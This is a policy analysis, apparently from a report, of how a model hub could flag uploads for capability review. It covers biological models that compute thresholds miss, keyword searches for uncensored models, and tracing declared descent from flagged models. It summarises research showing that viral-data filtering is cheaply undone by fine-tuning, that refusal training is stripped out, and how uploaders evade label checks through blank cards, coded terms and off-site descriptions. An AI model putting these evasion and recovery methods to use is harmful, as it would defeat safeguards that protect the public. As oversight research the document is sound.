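Thresholds based on size and training compute miss most biological models, including some that could help a person do serious harm. Biological models learn from data such as protein sequences, DNA or molecular structures rather than text. Scientists use them to design medicines, vaccines and enzymes. But a model that predicts how mutations change a virus is useful both to someone developing a vaccine and to someone who wants to make the virus more dangerous. A domain trigger would send an upload to capability review because of its subject, regardless of its size.

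### How small the models are

ESM-2 is a widely used family of protein language models. Biologists write a protein's chain of amino acids as a string of letters, and ESM-2 learns by guessing hidden letters. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained their own models to the ESM-2 design in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. The table compares the training compute for three of these sizes, estimated with the formula C ≈ 6ND, with 10^23 FLOP, the EU's lowest threshold.

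| Parameters | Training compute | Share of 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 1.5 × 10^19 | 0.015% |
| 650 million | 1.2 × 10^21 | 1.2% |
| 3 billion | 5.7 × 10^21 | 5.7% |

The original ESM-2 developers trained for about three times as many steps, which would still leave their 3-billion-parameter model well under the threshold.

Some models that design proteins need even less compute. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, gives 2.14 × 10^20 FLOP for RFdiffusion, which designs proteins that do not exist in nature. One A100 chip running at full speed could do that in about eight days. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, took 1.38 × 10^23 FLOP, over 600 times as much. Rivera thinks that designing new proteins could create more hazards than predicting structures. If so, a compute limit ranks these two models in the wrong order.

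He also describes a ranking of 72 models that predict the effects of mutations. GEMME, which has only a handful of parameters, came tenth, ahead of some much larger protein language models. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), likewise finds that purpose-built tools still outperform large biological models on specific tasks.

Size does matter within a model family. Maiwald and colleagues' models became clearly better at predicting mutation effects as they grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. But a hub can't choose one size limit that works for GEMME, ESM-2 and a chatbot.

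A model's domain also determines which test the hub should run. Most capability tests for language models consist of questions and answers, but a model that outputs protein sequences can't answer questions or refuse requests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that biological models can't recognize a user's intent, so safety depends mostly on controls outside the model.

### Signals in the files and on the model card

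The table lists the signs of biology that a hub could look for.

| Signal | Where it comes from | What a biological model may show |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer vocabulary | File | Amino-acid letters, or the four letters of DNA |
| Tensor names and shapes | File | An input table with only a few dozen rows |
| Architecture | File | A design known from biology, such as ESM |
| Software library | Declared, though the files may confirm it | A package for proteins or molecules |
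| Task tag | Declared | "Protein design", or a general label such as "fill-mask" |
| Datasets | Declared | A protein or genome database |
| Linked paper | Declared | The training data, purpose and laboratory tests |

The vocabulary is probably the best of these for models that read biological sequences. A general language model usually has tens of thousands of tokens, while a protein model needs only one for each of the 20 standard amino acids and a few extras. The hub can check this even if the tokenizer file is missing, because the model's input table has one row per token and the header gives the table's shape. Some DNA models read six letters at a time, which gives 4^6 = 4,096 possible combinations, also an unusual vocabulary size for a text model.

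A small vocabulary doesn't prove that a model is biological. A speech recogniser that spells out English words has about 30 symbols too, so the program has to check which symbols they are. A genome model and a text model may have the same vocabulary if both read raw bytes. The hub could settle doubtful cases by giving the model some harmless proteins and shuffled versions of them. A model that has learned about proteins should predict the real ones better.

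Models that work with the positions of atoms may have no tokenizer. For these, the hub would compare the architecture and tensor names with those of known biological models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* could supply the starting list. Its accompanying database holds over 1,100 models in nine categories, according to Epoch AI.

The information uploaders declare about their models is often incomplete across the hub, and very few models list a domain, but it may be more complete for biological models. Many of these come from academics, and models with a linked paper are more likely to declare their datasets. A paper is also the most likely place to find out whether the developers used data on dangerous viruses or tested the model's designs in a laboratory.

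### Rules that narrow biology down

A rule that triggers review for every biology model would flag many that have nothing to do with pathogens. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security warned in 2024 that the US government's definition of chemical and biological models covered a broad range of models, many of which couldn't cause severe harm. The Center proposed reviewing a biological model if its developers claim a worrying capability, if it was trained on highly sensitive data, or if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP. The compute figure came from the revoked Executive Order 14110.

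The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) set this threshold, a thousand times lower than the general one of 10^26, for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Companies training models above either threshold had to report their training plans, who held the weights, and safety test results to the government. The biological threshold was to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined a replacement. RFdiffusion would have fallen below it by a factor of more than 400. A model trained on the 315 billion tokens that Maiwald and colleagues used would need about 53 billion parameters to reach the threshold.

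Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for NTI, sort models by what they could contribute to misuse. They define four levels and give an example of each:

| NTI level | Example | Who may download the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad protein or genome model without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users |
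| 3, medium | A model that designs variants of a virus used in gene therapy to evade immunity, and is unlikely to work for other viruses | The same, with a reason to use it |
| 4, high | A model trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data | The same, with a specific project that needs it |

A model may belong at a higher level if its developers used new experimental data, if it can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many organisms. Carter and Butchello intend the levels as guidance for developers who lack the expertise for a full risk assessment, so a hub would have to turn them into questions that a program or a reviewer can answer. The access rules are easier to adopt because Hugging Face already lets model owners require registration and a licence agreement, which would partly meet the check for level 2.

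Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, grade data instead of models. Their Biosecurity Data Levels run from BDL-0 to BDL-4:

- BDL-0 is everything not named in the other levels. It includes the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions.
- BDL-1 covers sequences and protein structures from viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi.
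- BDL-2 covers data on traits such as host range in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals.
- BDL-3 covers data that links viruses likely to infect humans with traits such as transmissibility and virulence.
- BDL-4 covers data on variants in which such traits are stronger than in known natural strains, for virus families that could cause human pandemics.

A hub could give each model the level of the most sensitive data in its training set. That would extend the proposal, which mainly concerns new, unpublished data. The hub would also need an honest list of the training datasets, because the weights don't contain one. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said that tools for detecting sensitive training data still had to be developed.

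The three rules give quite different results for the same models. The table applies them to AlphaFold 3, to the 7-billion-parameter version of the genome model Evo 2, and to a chemistry language model that reads molecules written as strings of symbols.

| | Executive Order 14110 | NTI level | Data level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | Above the threshold, if its data count as sequences | Probably 1 | BDL-1 if trained on viral structures |
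| Evo 2 (7 billion) | Above the threshold if trained on more than 2.4 trillion tokens | 2 | BDL-0 as released |
| Chemistry language model | Only the general threshold applies | Depends on what it designs | BDL-0 |

Rivera counts AlphaFold 3 as over the order's threshold, although three-dimensional structures may not legally count as "sequence data". The model most closely resembles NTI's example for level 1. Public collections of protein structures include viral proteins, so AlphaFold 3 would be at BDL-1 under the data levels unless its developers had removed those proteins.

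Whether the order applies to Evo 2 depends on a token count that the hub can't read from the file. Evo 2 is almost exactly the kind of model NTI gives as its example for level 2. But its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes from its training data, which lowers it to BDL-0. Evo 2 therefore ranks as riskier than the structure predictor under NTI's levels but less risky under the data levels. The rankings differ because NTI considers how broadly a model can be used, whereas the data levels are based only on training data.

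The chemistry model mostly falls outside these rules because molecules written as strings are not biological sequences, and the data levels cover pathogens. NTI has a category for designing small molecules and lists new toxins among the possible misuses. A hub worried about chemical weapons would still need to write most of the rule itself.

I think NTI's levels are the best guide for a reviewer, and the best question to ask about a dataset is which data level it falls under.

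### What further training does to filtered models

Developers have tried to make open biological models safer by leaving viral data out of training. If the effect lasted through fine-tuning, a hub could clear a filtered model once and pay little attention to versions fine-tuned from it.

Maiwald and colleagues provide the best test of this so far, because they trained each filtered model alongside an unfiltered one of the same size. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The loss grew with model size. At 3 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins fell by 0.124 on average, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking.

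The team then trained the filtered models further on the kinds of data they had removed, which restored nearly all of the lost performance. This took at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or less than $80 of rented computing. That is about 0.4% of the model's original training compute, so it would not set off a trigger based on added compute or meet the EU's one-third threshold.

An earlier study, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), reached a similar result with Evo 2. The researchers recovered abilities in the 7-billion-parameter version that filtering was meant to remove. According to Scale AI, a company that took part in the study, this took less than an hour on one chip. The model's internal layers also held some of the relevant information before any further training. But its predictions of mutation effects remained poor, with a correlation of about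 0.2, which Scale AI considers far too low for reliable malicious use.

Maiwald and colleagues measured prediction, not harm, so their results don't show that anyone can turn a filtered model into a weapon for $80. They tested one family of models, with a single training run for each version, and left out the cost of finding suitable data, though most of the data for proteins is public. Recovery cost more for larger models, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a way to alter a genome model's weights so that further training is less effective. Still, undoing the filtering seems cheap enough that a hub can't rely on it.

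The two studies also bear on the data levels. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs data on a kind of virus to predict it well, though they acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering mainly affected the virus families they had removed, which supports the assumption, but the information left in Evo 2's internal layers is evidence against it.

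A fine-tune shouldn't inherit its parent model's clearance. Evo 2 is BDL-0 as released, but a fine-tune trained on viral genomes would be BDL-1 or higher. Reviewers can't tell the two apart from their files, since both have the same vocabulary, architecture and tensor shapes.

A performance test might show which fine-tuned models need expert review. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security suggests turning existing benchmarks into safety tests, starting with ProteinGym, a collection of 217 datasets of measured mutation effects. Maiwald and colleagues used 31 of its datasets for viral proteins. A hub could test a fine-tune and its parent on those datasets, and send the fine-tune to an expert if it scored clearly higher. The centre advises against asking models for dangerous designs, because a biological model might produce one that nobody had thought of. It also recommends keeping detailed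 results private, which makes sense here, since a public ranking would point people to the most capable models.

### The burden on harmless research

Rivera argues that restricting access to biological design tools is not currently justified. Experts haven't agreed on which threats they want to prevent, and the academics who build most of these tools can't afford to run a controlled service. Restrictions also make it harder for scientists to check or improve a model. When DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 without its code, researchers protested in an open letter that reviewers had been unable to test it properly. Rivera wants the government to define capabilities of concern first and then set thresholds for them.

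In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an academic at the University of Virginia says that promotion committees have only recently begun to reward researchers for putting open weights on Hugging Face, and that most would give little credit for a model with managed access. Carter and Butchello's interviewees also worried that checks on users favour established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South.

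These are good objections to restricting models by default, but they apply less to a trigger that only leads to a test. An automatic test that takes an hour delays a biologist very little, but if every protein model has to wait weeks for an expert, some researchers will put their weights on another site, where the hub can't test them.

The number of false alarms may be manageable because biology is a small part of what hubs receive. Suppose that 20 (an invented figure) of the 3,140 daily uploads are biological. Flagging all of them would give a false-alarm rate of at most 0.64%. If only two of the 20 involved viral data and the hub could identify them, flagging just those two would lower the rate to 0.06% or less. The hub could then run the automatic test on all biological models and send only those involving viral data to an expert.

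The hub would have to do most of this work itself. Epoch AI found documented risk assessments for only 2.5% of the models in its database. It found safeguards for 3.2% of models overall and 1.4% of biological models other than language models.

### When the tags are blank

Uploaders can leave the task, dataset and paper fields empty without penalty, and many do so with no intent to hide anything. A domain trigger that depended on those fields would be one of the easiest to avoid. It would also be unfair, because it would flag careful academics who fill in the fields and miss uploaders who leave them blank.

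A model's files include its vocabulary, tensor shapes and architecture even when the model card is blank, because the model can't run without them. An uploader could disguise the labels, but standard software would then fail to load the model or misread its input, and downloaders would need extra code and an explanation to use it. Even with disguised labels, the input table would have only a few dozen rows. A hub could have a person look at any sizeable model with a tiny vocabulary that the hub's program can't identify. An adapter may have no vocabulary of its own, so the hub would have to check its base model.

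File signals don't work for general language models. If someone fine-tunes a chatbot on virology papers or builds a chemistry model from a general language model, the tokenizer and architecture remain those of the original model. The hub then has to rely on what the uploader writes, the models it was derived from, or its answers to test questions.

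## Stated purpose, names and tags

A chatbot fine-tuned to write malware can have the same size, vocabulary and architecture as one fine-tuned to write poetry. Often the quickest way to tell them apart is to read their names, because uploaders who want an audience say what their models are for. A stated-purpose trigger sends a model to review based on what its uploader says about it. This trigger costs very little to run and would flag thousands of models today, but it is the easiest one to avoid because anyone can rename a model.

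### Searching and reading

A program searches names, tags and model cards for terms that announce a purpose, such as "uncensored" or "NSFW" ("not safe for work", which usually means sexual content). A person or a language model then reads the hits and discards those that use the term for another reason. For example, a developer might write "NSFW" to explain that the training data contained no such content, and the card of a model that detects toxic comments will mention toxicity throughout.

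In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how well each step works on its own for finding uncensored language models, which answer harmful requests that other models refuse. Their test set had 2,436 models, half uncensored and half with documented safety training. Keyword matching sorted 74% of them correctly, and a language model that read the metadata sorted 85%. A third method, which also used the declared links between models and datasets, reached 99%.

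The test favoured keyword matching, since 866 of its 1,218 uncensored models were included because they carried the tag "Uncensored". Even so, keyword matching seems to have raised many false alarms. The published precision and recall appear to be averages over the uncensored and safety-trained halves of the test. If so, keyword matching must have caught nearly all the uncensored models and also flagged about half of the safety-trained ones. The safety-trained models came from companies and non-profits, whose model cards often warn about harmful output, so the false-alarm rate would probably be lower for the short cards that most uploaders write. Warnings could also mislead the best method, which labelled Meta's Llama-3.2-1B as uncensored although Meta had trained the model for safety and only added a disclaimer about its output.

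A hub could drop the keyword step. Outside researchers need it because they have to go through the hub's search engine, but the hub has all the text, and a language model could easily process each day's cards. If two-thirds of the 3,140 daily uploads have a card, and the typical card is 238 words long, the total is about half a million words a day, or perhaps a few million allowing for the long ones.

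### The 10a Labs search

The most detailed search for uncensored language models is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers Hugging Face repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026. The team searched for 43 terms that strongly suggest somebody has removed a model's safety training, and 12 more that suggest it only in context, including Chinese and Japanese terms. They also collected everything 15 known producers had published and searched the datasets on Hugging Face.

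This gave 17,727 candidate repositories. OpenAI's GPT-5 classified 12,360 of them, or about 70%, as linked to the removal of safety training. Of these, 3,471 were original uncensored models, 8,164 were compressed copies, 547 were merges and 178 were datasets.

The candidates behind the 70% include all the repositories of the 15 producers, whether or not they matched a keyword, so the figure is not the precision of a keyword search. That precision could be higher or lower, because some producers publish almost only uncensored models while others also publish many other things. 10a Labs did not report it separately.

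Nobody checked GPT-5's answers by hand either. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) gave GPT-5 a similar job with image models and compared its answers on 500 of them with those of two human experts. About 88% of the harmful labels GPT-5 assigned were correct, and it found about 94% of those the experts had assigned. If it was as precise for 10a Labs, about 10,900 of the 12,360 repositories are genuine, but this is only a rough estimate because the tasks differ.

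Precision also depends on the purpose of the search. A repository can be a correct hit for "uncensored" and still contain a model too weak to need review. For capability review, the precision of this search is surely far below 70%.

The miss rate is unknown because 10a Labs looked only at repositories that matched its terms or belonged to its list of producers. An uncensored model with a neutral name and an owner not on that list would not be among the 17,727. 10a Labs acknowledges that it measured neither precision nor recall (the share of relevant models that a search finds).

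A hub could measure its search's miss rate for uncensored models by testing a random sample of unflagged language models with a few dozen harmful requests each. Sampling would work better here than for dangerous models, because uncensored models are much more common. At the peak in early 2026, 10a Labs counted 1,077 uploads of uncensored models in a month, about 1% of all uploads to the hub. If uploaders hid one such model for every two they announced, about 1 in 200 unflagged uploads would be uncensored, and a sample of 1,000 would contain about five. The hub would have to exclude models that never had safety training, since they also answer harmful requests.

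### Other counts from keywords

Lin and colleagues found 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, which by their account hosted over 700,000 language models. Installing all of them, at ten minutes each, would take a single machine more than 13 years, so they applied their method to only 17,104 models, most of which they found by searching for 15 terms. Their count is therefore a minimum, like that of 10a Labs.

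The two totals are similar but cover different sets of models. 10a Labs counted models whose safety training somebody had deliberately removed. Lin and colleagues included models that never had safety training, such as the original Mistral 7B, which had been downloaded almost 20 million times. Compressed copies make up 66% of the 10a Labs collection and 75% of Lin and colleagues' collection.

Only 1,916 of the 11,598 models (16.5%) carried Hugging Face's "Not-For-All-Audiences" label. A trigger that relied on this label would have missed about five out of six of them.

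Keyword studies of image models report even larger numbers. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counts over 34,000 downloadable model variants made to produce images of identifiable people, nearly all of them on Civitai, a hub for image models. Of the 2,000 examined more closely, 96% targeted women. According to their metadata, many were intended for sexual images, which Civitai's terms did not allow.

Wang and colleagues searched eight hubs with 99 keywords taken from the hubs' own rules, such as "nudify" and "weapon". They found 23,947 image models advertised for purposes that at least one hub prohibits or restricts. About 76% were for sexual content and 38% for copyrighted characters, and some were for both. They counted each version of a model separately, as well as copies on different hubs. Only 621 of the models were on Hugging Face.

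| | How the team found candidates | Candidates | Judged relevant | Human or practical check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 55 terms and 15 producers | 17,727 | 12,360 | None |
| Lin and colleagues | Mostly 15 terms | 17,104 | 11,598 | Harmful requests to 84 models |
| Wang and colleagues | 99 terms on eight hubs | 28,948 | 23,947 | Experts labelled 500 models |

The last row starts from the image models left after Wang and colleagues removed other files. Their 94% recall applies only to this pool, so it doesn't account for any model that the 99 keywords missed.

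### Willingness and ability

Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests. Removing this training changes which requests a model refuses, but it doesn't necessarily add knowledge. A small model with no information about a power station's software still can't attack that software once its refusals are removed, and it gives wrong answers to requests it used to refuse.

Lin and colleagues tested willingness by giving 55 harmful requests to each of 84 uncensored models and 22 safety-trained ones. On average, the uncensored models complied with 69% of the requests and the safety-trained models with 23%. For malware requests, the figures were 89% and 30%. Two language models rated how harmful the answers were on a 5-point scale, and the uncensored models averaged above 4 while the safety-trained models averaged below 2. Nobody ran the malware, and a rater can give a high score to code that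 doesn't work.

Few researchers have tested whether ability changes as well. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two open models with versions altered not to refuse requests. Each week, all four models predicted whether each of 60 Polish stocks would rise or fall. The altered versions predicted rises more often, by 12 percentage points in one pair and 7 in the other, but none of the four showed any skill. This is only weak evidence that removing refusals changes a model's inclinations and not its abilities, because weekly stock movements are so hard to predict that the test might have missed a real difference in ability. The paper is also a draft by one independent researcher and includes no dangerous tasks.

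The developer of Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models, filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2, so that version lacked the ability to produce them from the start. Users complained about this and went back to other versions. *Video Deepfake Abuse* counts 186 derivatives of version 2 tagged as sexual on Civitai, compared with 37,075 for version 1 and 19,015 for the later SDXL. Changes in the model's design may explain part of the gap, but a model that doesn't refuse requests is evidently of little use to people if it lacks the ability to fulfill them.

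Further training can add ability, however. An adapter trained on photographs of one person lets an image model depict someone who was absent from its original training data. Some of the language models that Lin and colleagues found had extra training in offensive cybersecurity, which could have given them new abilities. A hub therefore needs to know whether an "uncensored" model has only lost its refusals or has also learned from new data. The model card may include this information, but 10a Labs found that 21% of the originals had nothing in their metadata about how they were made.

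### Review or moderation

Content moderators decide whether an upload breaks the hub's rules, while capability reviewers test what a model can do. A stated purpose should lead to capability review only if the test result could change the hub's decision. For example, if a model is named as a tool for undressing a particular actress, the hub can decide what to do with it without testing how well it works.

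| What the uploader declares | Where it should go | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual stories or role-play | Moderation | The hub's content rules cover it |
| Images of a real person | Moderation, urgently if sexual | The harm doesn't depend on advanced ability |
| Refusals removed, no new training data | The base model's review | Ability is probably about the same |
| Training for hacking or work with pathogens | Capability review | The training may have added ability |

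The third row works only if reviewers tested the base model's underlying ability. If they cleared the model because it refused their questions, that clearance doesn't hold for a version that doesn't refuse. They would have to review one such version properly, and the result could then apply to its exact copies.

Sorting by purpose would make the workload much smaller. Lin and colleagues linked 413 of their 11,598 models to offensive cybersecurity and 807 to unrestricted coding, based on the functions that uploaders declared. Another 3,446 were for sexual or similar role-play, and 5,056 offered uncensored content in general. 10a Labs counted about 35 uncensored uploads a day at the peak. If the same shares applied to those uploads, about one a day would be for hacking, and at most four for hacking or coding. A hub could review that many in some depth.

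Checking stated purposes, names and tags would still miss general models that people use for hacking. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious. The hacking tools it examined ran on ordinary uncensored models, with malicious instructions supplied by the tools' makers. A hub would have found no mention of this on the model cards. The lack of a declared hacking purpose is therefore not a good reason to exempt a capable base model from the review in the third row.

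Moderators could use the same search results for the first two rows, and there are many models to find. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that Hugging Face had removed some, but not all, of the models Transformer's journalists had pointed out. About a year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found many others on the site and reported that most of the users from the earlier investigation still appeared to have accounts.

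### What uploaders lose by renaming

Renaming a model requires no technical work, but it makes the model harder for its intended users to find. How much this deters uploaders from renaming depends on how people find models.

Some evidence suggests that labels matter a great deal. One account, which made 936 of the compressed copies in the 10a Labs collection, chose models by searching their metadata for uncensoring keywords. It probably wouldn't have copied a model without those words, and compressed copies are the versions most people can run at home. Lin and colleagues looked at malicious services on 52 websites that used uncensored models. In 85% of cases, the model's declared functions closely matched the service. The services' developers may have found those models by reading the labels, though they could also have followed a recommendation.

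Few uploaders seem to disguise their labels so far. Wang and colleagues found 66 models, or 0.3% of the total, with altered spellings of sensitive words in their names. This is a minimum, since their keyword search was likely to miss disguised names.

A well-known model doesn't need a label to attract users. The Dolphin family of uncensored models powers 30% of the GitHub applications in the 10a Labs study, although its name doesn't indicate its purpose. Labels matter most to newcomers without a reputation. A hub can partly compensate for missing labels by reading everything that known producers upload, as 10a Labs did.

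People can also find an unlabelled tool by what it does. AI Forensics, the group behind the June 2026 test of undressing demos, put its own image-editing demo on Hugging Face without tagging it as adult. The demo collected requests but produced no images. Engadget reported that it received 1,081 submissions in a week and that 73% were sexual. According to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), 83% of the sexual requests sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Visitors evidently assumed that an image editor might do this. A demo is easier to try than a model that people have to download, so an unlabelled model file would probably attract fewer visitors.

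Communities can also replace an obvious word with a coded one. *Video Deepfake Abuse* reports that searches for seven terms people associate with sexual deepfakes returned over 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face. One of the terms was "realistic", which also describes many harmless image models, and according to the study, no single term proves what a model is for. A hub can learn the coded words as easily as a new user can, so it could still find the models by searching. But its reviewers would have to sort through the irrelevant results, which someone browsing for a model can ignore.

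The most effective way to evade label-based rules is to keep the labels on another website. Wang and colleagues traced 942 Hugging Face repositories that store image models for CivArchive, a site that indexes models from many hubs, including models their original hubs have banned. Of these repositories, 62% had no model card and another 18% had an empty one. Users read the description on CivArchive and follow a link to the file, so they lose almost nothing when the Hugging Face page is blank.

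But CivArchive is public, so the hub could collect the links there that lead to its own files and treat the accompanying descriptions as if they were on the model card. This wouldn't work for private chat groups, which reach fewer people.

A missing model card can't be the only trigger for review, because about a third of Hugging Face models have none and reviewing them all would mean roughly 1,000 reviews a day. A missing card combined with an unusually large number of model files would be far more selective. Over a third of the archive repositories held more than 100 model files each, and two held the same 9,982 files.

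Uploaders can also cause false alarms on purpose. Wang and colleagues found four developers who had put 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases into the cards of 12 image models. The phrases had nothing to do with the models. The developers wanted to trace unauthorised copies, and the phrases could also get those copies removed from strictly moderated platforms. A plain keyword filter would flag these cards, but a person or a language model reading them would probably detect that the text made no sense.

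## Declared descent from a flagged model

A descent trigger sends an upload to capability review when its declared ancestors include a flagged model, which is a model on the hub's list of those whose descendants need review. An uploader who never mentions hacking may still state which model the upload was made from. If the hub has already found a dangerous ability in that parent, the link is better evidence than the new model's size or tags.

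### The base-model field

Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation describes an optional metadata field, base_model, where the uploader enters the parent model's identifier, or a list of identifiers for a merge. The hub then infers whether the upload is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantised copy, and the uploader can override the result. Visitors can use the field to find everything made from a given model. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* includes the field only "if applicable". OpenCSG's *Model Tree* describes a similar tree on another hub, with the same four relations.

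These links form family trees, although a merged model has several parents and so connects separate branches. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) mapped the trees on Hugging Face in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, calling the result the Model Atlas, and examined the depth of over 314,000 models. More than 96% of the computer-vision models were one step from the original model in their tree, compared with 55% of the language models. Over 5% of the language models were at least five steps away, and Laufer and colleagues found a few chains of nearly 40 generations. A rule that checked only the immediate parent would therefore reach the original model for most computer-vision models but miss the distant ancestors of many language models.

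Model family trees grow mainly through fine-tunes. Horwitz and colleagues found that 99.41% of quantised copies had no declared descendants. In the IBM family that Laufer and colleagues traced, only two of the eighteen direct derivatives, both fine-tunes, had derivatives of their own.

### Who puts a model on the list

The most direct way to build the list of flagged models is through the hub's own capability review, with reviewers adding any model in which they find a dangerous ability. Developers could also propose their own models. Hugging Face's checklist recommends gated access, which requires users to meet conditions before downloading, for models with both beneficial and harmful uses. A hub could ask developers who gate a model for this reason whether its descendants need review.

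Outside researchers already report malware this way. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes reporting several malicious models to Hugging Face, which removed one of them within two days. A government institute that tests models could supply entries too. But declared descent won't help much if the entry is for a model stolen from a company, because the thief has no reason to name the parent.

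Each entry should give the reason for flagging, so that reviewers know which ability to look for in a descendant. The hub should also confirm outside reports before acting on them, because one entry can send thousands of models to review and a competitor might submit a false report.

Entries have to outlast the models they describe. Of 33,870 parent models that Horwitz and colleagues identified, 1,612 no longer existed on the hub. One of them, a version of Stable Diffusion, still had 3,038 references pointing to its missing page. When a hub removes a dangerous model, it should keep the model's identifier and list of parents, or it will lose track of the descendants it needs to find.

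### Following the links

For each upload, a program would go through these steps:

1. Read the parents that the uploader declares.
2. Check each parent against the flagged list. If it isn't there, read its own parents and check those, and so on up the tree.
3. Stop on each branch at the first flagged ancestor, or at a model with no declared parent.
4. If there is a flagged ancestor, use the links in between to decide whether the upload inherits an earlier verdict or needs its own review.

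| Relation to the parent | What the hub does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Applies the parent's verdict | The weights are the same |
| Quantised copy | Applies the parent's verdict | The weights are nearly the same |
| Fine-tune | Reviews it | New training may have added ability |
| Adapter | Reviews it together with its base model | Same reason |
| Merge | Reviews it | It may combine abilities that no single parent has |

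Whether an upload needs review depends on every step in its descent from the flagged model. Suppose somebody fine-tunes a flagged model and somebody else uploads five quantised copies of the fine-tune. The hub can't apply the flagged model's verdict to the copies, because the fine-tune may behave differently. It applies the fine-tune's verdict instead, so it reviews the fine-tune once and holds the copies until it has the result. If reviewers clear the fine-tune, they clear its copies too. A model made by training the cleared fine-tune further still needs its own review, because the flagged model is still one of its ancestors.

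The hub's four relations don't include exact copies, which it would have to recognise by comparing files. Horwitz and colleagues also found the quantised label on some models that weren't quantised and missing from some that were, so they recommend checking the number format of the weights instead. That check shows whether a file is quantised, but not whether somebody fine-tuned the model first. A hub should therefore compare a declared copy's weights with the original's before it lets the copy inherit a clearance.

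In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) found the relation blank for more than half of the 317,133 language models they studied. They trained a program to fill in missing metadata from a model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. It predicted the architecture type correctly for 97.7% of models and the task for 91.3%. Adding the predicted relations increased the number of chains they could trace from 31,795 to 131,788.

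This method helps with the fourth step but not the first, because it predicts how a model was made from its parent, not which model the parent was. The additional chains also depend on predictions that could be wrong. If the program mistakes a fine-tune for a quantised copy, the fine-tune could go unreviewed. It is safer to treat an unknown relation as a fine-tune. This would often be right, since fine-tuning became the most common pattern (57% of chains) once the gaps were filled.

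### What inheritance saves

The search for uncensored models by 10a Labs shows roughly how many reviews this rule could avoid. Reviewing its 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies separately would take 11,635 reviews. If the copies inherit their originals' verdicts, the hub needs only 3,471 reviews, or 70% fewer. With the 547 merges, which need their own reviews, the hub needs 4,018 reviews instead of 12,182, or 67% fewer.

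These figures hold only if every copy can be linked to its original. If only half could be linked, the saving on originals and copies would fall to 35%. The saving could also be larger, because 10a Labs counted repositories rather than distinct sets of weights, and some of the originals may be duplicates of each other.

Inheritance also lets the hub act on the versions people use. Horwitz and colleagues found that for half of the models with descendants, the descendants together had more downloads than the original model. Removing only a dangerous original would leave its descendants available.

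A few organisations produce many of the copies. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied the download history of 851,000 models and found a growing group of developers who compress, adapt and repackage other people's models. One of them, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of the downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, more than any other developer. The hub could get much of the saving by persuading such organisations to fill in the base_model field, and a request may be enough. In the 2024 discussion *Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, julien-c, of Hugging Face's staff, suggested adding the field to a repository of quantised copies. The owner liked the result and promised to include it from then on.

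### Flagging a popular base model

The same rule can produce thousands of false alarms if the flagged model is popular. Horwitz and colleagues counted about 17,500 models in the Mistral-7B family. Flagging the original would send all of its fine-tunes and merges to review, and most of them are probably harmless. Running a one-hour automated test on every model in the family would take a single machine two years, and giving each a week of expert review would take more than 300 working years.

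New uploads would keep adding to the queue. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found a declared base model for 568,496 of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, or 29.6%. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, accounted for 69% of new derivatives by February 2026. At 3,140 uploads a day, that would mean about 930 declared derivatives, about 640 of them descended from Qwen models. If a hub flagged every Qwen base model and nearly all the descendants were harmless, the false-alarm rate would be around 20%. The Qwen count and the false-alarm rate are probably too high, because *The ATOM Report* covers language models and the hub also receives many image models.

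Reviewing a flagged model's descendants would achieve little while the base model stayed available, since anyone who wanted its abilities could download it directly. Reviewing them makes more sense if the base is restricted, meaning its weights aren't supposed to circulate freely, or if fine-tuning could release an ability that the base normally refuses to use. Where possible, the hub should flag a smaller branch of the model family. For example, if somebody trains a Qwen model for hacking, the hub can flag that fine-tune and leave the other Qwen derivatives alone.

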